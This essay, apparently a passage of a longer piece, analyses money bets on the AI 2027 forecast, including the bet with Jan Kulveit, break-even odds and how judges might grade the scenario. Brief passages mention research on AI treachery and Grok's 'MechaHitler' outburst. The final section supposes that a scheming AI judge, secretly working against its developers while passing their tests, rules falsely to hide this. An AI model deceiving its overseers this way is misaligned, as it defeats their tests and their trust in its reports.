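Their views on when the Automated Coder will arrive affect how much the bet is worth to each of them, but not which side is attractive. The bet is worth $10 to someone who gives the condition a 50% chance and $1 to someone who gives it 5%. The people who most doubt that AI will soon take over coding therefore have the least reason to make conditional bets about what comes next, which may partly explain why the team received so few.

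### Winning money after a catastrophe

Lifland would also have to collect his $60 in a world with superintelligence, where AI may have killed everyone or made everyone so rich that $60 hardly matters.

On the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the launch post by Kokotajlo and colleagues, a commenter offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. The commenter accepted that such a bet does not work for people who are certain that doom or utopia will soon follow human-level AI, but called that certainty "a super extreme view".

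That is a good answer for anyone who is less than certain. Let *w* be the chance that money still matters if the bettor wins. Someone who stakes *a* to win *b* then breaks even when *p* × *w* × *b* = (1 − *p*) × *a*, so

*p* = *a* / (*a* + *w* × *b*).

At equal stakes and *w* = 1, the break-even probability is the usual 50%. It rises to 67% if there is a 50% chance that winnings will be worthless (*w* = 0.5). Better odds can make up for this unless *w* approaches zero.

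The problem is smaller for the bet with Basch. A superhuman coder comes near the start of the intelligence explosion, about three years before AI kills nearly everyone in the worse ending of AI 2027, so the team should have time to spend the $100 if it wins.

A prepaid bet gets around the problem almost entirely. The sceptic pays $100 now, and the believer repays a larger sum at the end of 2028 if there is still no superhuman coder. A believer who thinks there is a 40% chance of having to repay should accept any repayment up to $250. A sceptic who thinks the chance is 90% needs at least $111. (Interest would raise both figures a little.)

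This is much like a loan, and a believer who wants money before a catastrophe might do better borrowing from a bank. The commenter advised taking bank loans first, until another one is no longer worthwhile, and then taking the bet as well. This can make sense because the believer would still have to repay the bank if AI arrives and everyone survives, but would owe nothing on the bet. But the sceptic has to trust that someone who doubted money would matter in 2029 will still have some left. There is no sign that anyone on the team accepted the commenter's offer.

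Basch and the team each staked only $100, which either could lose without much noticing, so the bet is weak evidence of how confident they are. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, bet on whether AI will be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus put up $2,000 and Brundage $20,000, with the money going to charity, so Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. In the August 2026 growth bet, the two sides staked $300,000 between them, 1,500 times the combined stake of Basch and the team.

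## The bet with Jan Kulveit on whether AI 2027 would match an earlier forecast

Jan Kulveit has bet the team that AI 2027 will be less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast. Kulveit is an AI safety researcher who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University in Prague. If, as of April 2028, AI 2027 is as accurate as the older forecast, Kulveit pays the team $800. Otherwise, the team pays him $100.

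The judges will be "some subset" of Zvi Mowshowitz, Philip Tetlock (a psychologist who studies what makes forecasters accurate), the AI researcher Daniel Eth and the top three AI systems of the day. Kokotajlo and colleagues announced these terms in the same post as the bet with Basch, and no fuller version is known. Kulveit's reasons are not public either. As of December 2026, the bet is undecided and has 16 months to go.

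### Giving money away

The team stakes $100 to win $800, so it breaks even if its chance of winning is 100/900, or about 11%. Kulveit needs about an 89% chance of winning to break even.

At least one person on the team seems to have been that sure too. The writer of the announcement disagreed with Kokotajlo about the bet, called the 8:1 odds "criminal" and added that "we're basically giving money away to Jan". On the published terms, this makes sense only if the writer thought AI 2027 had less than an 11% chance of matching the older forecast. (It would also make sense if the team were staking the $800, but the terms have Kulveit doing that.)

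The writer had good reasons to be pessimistic. A forecaster whose best result was partly luck will usually do worse next time, and Kokotajlo has said he was lucky to get the exact years right. Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that the team had "no illusions" about being as lucky again.

The prize may also be worth less than $800, since the world will have superintelligence if AI 2027 is still accurate in April 2028. If there is a 50% chance that money still matters then, the team's break-even probability rises to 100 / (100 + 0.5 × 800), or 20%.

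### The forecast to match

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, 15 months before ChatGPT. In a footnote to AI 2027, he and his colleagues credit the earlier forecast with correctly predicting the rise of chatbots, AI that reasons in writing before it answers, the use of more computing power per answer, US controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the post year by year with Kokotajlo. One of the post's best predictions was that in 2025 companies would lose interest in making models bigger and would instead have them "run longer in bureaucracies of various designs", by which Kokotajlo meant groups of AI agents that call on each other and check each other's work. He also expected that safety researchers would set up situations in which an AI could benefit from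 treachery, and that the researchers would get confusing results and argue about them, which is a fair description of 2025. He predicted that the AI assistant would arrive in 2026.

Kokotajlo's forecast failed most clearly on propaganda. He expected AI-made propaganda and censorship to grow so much that by 2026 American liberals and conservatives would be using separate technology. He told Collier that he was probably wrong, but that he was still very uncertain about the size of the effect because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. He also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse.

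Other predictions are harder to score. Kokotajlo predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports in mid-2024 and that AI would first beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He correctly predicted capable AI agents in 2025, but thought companies would get them by training language models to play games like Diplomacy. Companies trained them on mathematics, coding and web research instead.

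### How AI 2027 has done so far

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their 2025 predictions in February 2026. For each prediction they could measure, they estimated how fast events had moved compared with the scenario, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast.

They had 15 such predictions, seven of them about computing power. To stop those seven from dominating, they averaged within each category before averaging across categories, which gave 58–66%. Treating all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. To their credit, they preferred the less flattering result, but the gap shows how much the headline figure of 65% depends on the averaging method.

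| Prediction | AI 2027 | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Whether time horizons grew as fast as forecast depends on what counts as the forecast. Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the team's 2025 model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 66% of the pace in the team's faulty graph.

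The grade for how much AI speeds up AI research was low mainly because the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of the speedup at the start of 2025. In the comments, it explained that its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. There had been real progress during the year, so the grade was arguably too harsh.

Most of the descriptive predictions were correct. AI agents that could book a trip appeared in mid-2025 but few people used them, while coding agents became popular. Some of the predictions were easy, and the authors admit that their account of how companies train AI to follow a written specification was already true when they published it. They also predicted that 2025 would bring no incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die, but then xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The prediction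 excluded behavior that users had deliberately prompted, and Grok's was partly prompted, so they left open whether the prediction was wrong.

By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70–90%. They had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 computing predictions, so this grade is not strictly comparable with the earlier one. They thought the scenario's account of early 2026, headed "Coding Automation", was "very on-point". They considered the next part, "China Wakes Up", less accurate, since there was no sign that China had merged its companies' AI projects. Their largest numerical error was on public concern, which had not risen in the poll they chose, although they thought AI was a much more prominent issue than a year earlier.

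AI 2027's predictions have had little independent grading. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and others, and ranked AI 2027 among the most accurate. But Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, based this ranking largely on the team's own figure of 70–90%. He did check one of the team's predictions, that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic had about $65 billion.

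That forecast of fast progress turned out too slow, which shows why pace is a poor measure of accuracy. If progress runs at 50% of the predicted pace on one measure and 150% on another, the average is 100%, though both predictions were badly wrong. The pace can also change quickly. Company valuations were at 44% of the predicted pace in the first grading, but a few months later a team member commented on the blog Second Thoughts that they were about on trend. The judges will therefore need to look at individual predictions as well as the average.

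The pace still gives a rough idea of what they might see in April 2028, 36 months after publication. At a constant 70% of the scenario's speed, the world would by then have reached its May 2027, when AI programs better than any person. At 90%, it would have reached December 2027, when AI is far better than people at everything.

The team's November forecast is more favorable to its side of the bet. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows it down. Even at 35%, the team would break even if the judges ruled for it in about a third of the cases where such AI arrives by then, or in a little over half if the prize is worth only half as much. At 8 to 1, the team's side is probably a good bet for anyone who trusts that forecast.

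### What would count as "as accurate"

The team wins if the forecasts tie, since AI 2027 only has to be as accurate as the older one. The judges have little other guidance.

Suppose events follow the scenario but run a year late. The 2021 post earned its reputation despite being about a year and a half off on export controls and about three years off on Diplomacy, so it would be inconsistent to fail AI 2027 over a one-year delay. But those two events came earlier than predicted, so everyone could see they had happened. If superintelligence has not arrived by April 2028, the judges can't tell whether it is a few months or decades away. The deadline therefore puts the team at a disadvantage, and a judge who wants to allow for lateness would have to forecast when superintelligence will arrive.

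Precision is another difficulty. Lifland told AXRP that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working out details is valuable even when a particular detail is unlikely. AI 2027 is detailed enough to give the number of chips in a Chinese data center. A scenario with 20 independent claims, each 90% likely, will contain two errors on average and has only a 12% chance of containing none. With five such claims, that chance is 59%. A judge who counts errors would therefore prefer the shorter list, even though both forecasters were equally good.

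The older post benefits from being less specific. Kokotajlo told Collier that its predictions about chip factories were not quantitative enough to judge how wrong they were. It is fairer to give more credit for specific claims. For instance, predicting revenue of $18 billion when the actual figure is $20 billion seems better than correctly predicting that revenue would cover training costs, which could be true of many different amounts.

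AI 2027 also looked less far ahead than the 2021 post, which should have made it easier. But Kokotajlo pointed out to Collier that it covers more technological change. The 2021 post went from AI that predicts text to chatbots and then to agents, while AI 2027 goes on to large organizations of AI agents, AI that keeps learning as it works, and the intelligence explosion. He thought this might make AI 2027 the harder forecast overall.

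Judges could allow for difficulty by asking how much each forecast improved on what well-informed people expected at the time. That would help the 2021 post, since few people then expected chatbots to matter so much. It would do little for the early part of AI 2027, since people who followed AI closely in 2025 found much of it unsurprising, but it could help a lot if the predictions for 2027 come true. However, the bet is about accuracy, and an easy forecast can also be accurate.

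It is also unclear how much of the 2021 post to compare. AI 2027 will be three years old in April 2028. When the 2021 post was that old, it had already been wrong about propaganda and chip supply, and its correct predictions about agents and assistants had not yet come true. Comparing the two at the same age would therefore help the AI 2027 team. AI 2027's two endings, which split before the end of 2027, might also help the team if the judges grade only the one closer to reality.

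### AI systems as judges

The six candidates could form 63 panels of one to six judges. Of these, 31 have an even number of members and could split evenly, and there is no published rule for resolving a tie.

The AI judges will probably be competent, since grading a forecast after the fact should be easier than making one. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), ordinary AI models were approaching the crowd's accuracy on the forecasting site Metaculus in May 2026, though still far behind its professional forecasters.

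The AI judges' independence is more doubtful. In March 2026 a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog posted an assessment by ChatGPT, which put progress at 70% of AI 2027's pace, with a range of 60–80%. ChatGPT had started from the team's own estimate of 65% and raised it slightly because of newer evidence. That is a sensible way to update the estimate, but it makes the result a poor check on the team's work. Human judges might also start from the team's figure, but three AI systems trained on much the same commentary are especially likely to share a mistake.

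Part of the forecast could also affect the judging. In AI 2027, the leading AI of late 2027 secretly works against its developers while appearing trustworthy in their tests. If that has come true by April 2028, one of the judges may be that AI, and it would have a strong reason to rule that this part of the scenario was wrong. Any human judges might notice, but the published terms also allow a panel made up entirely of AI systems.
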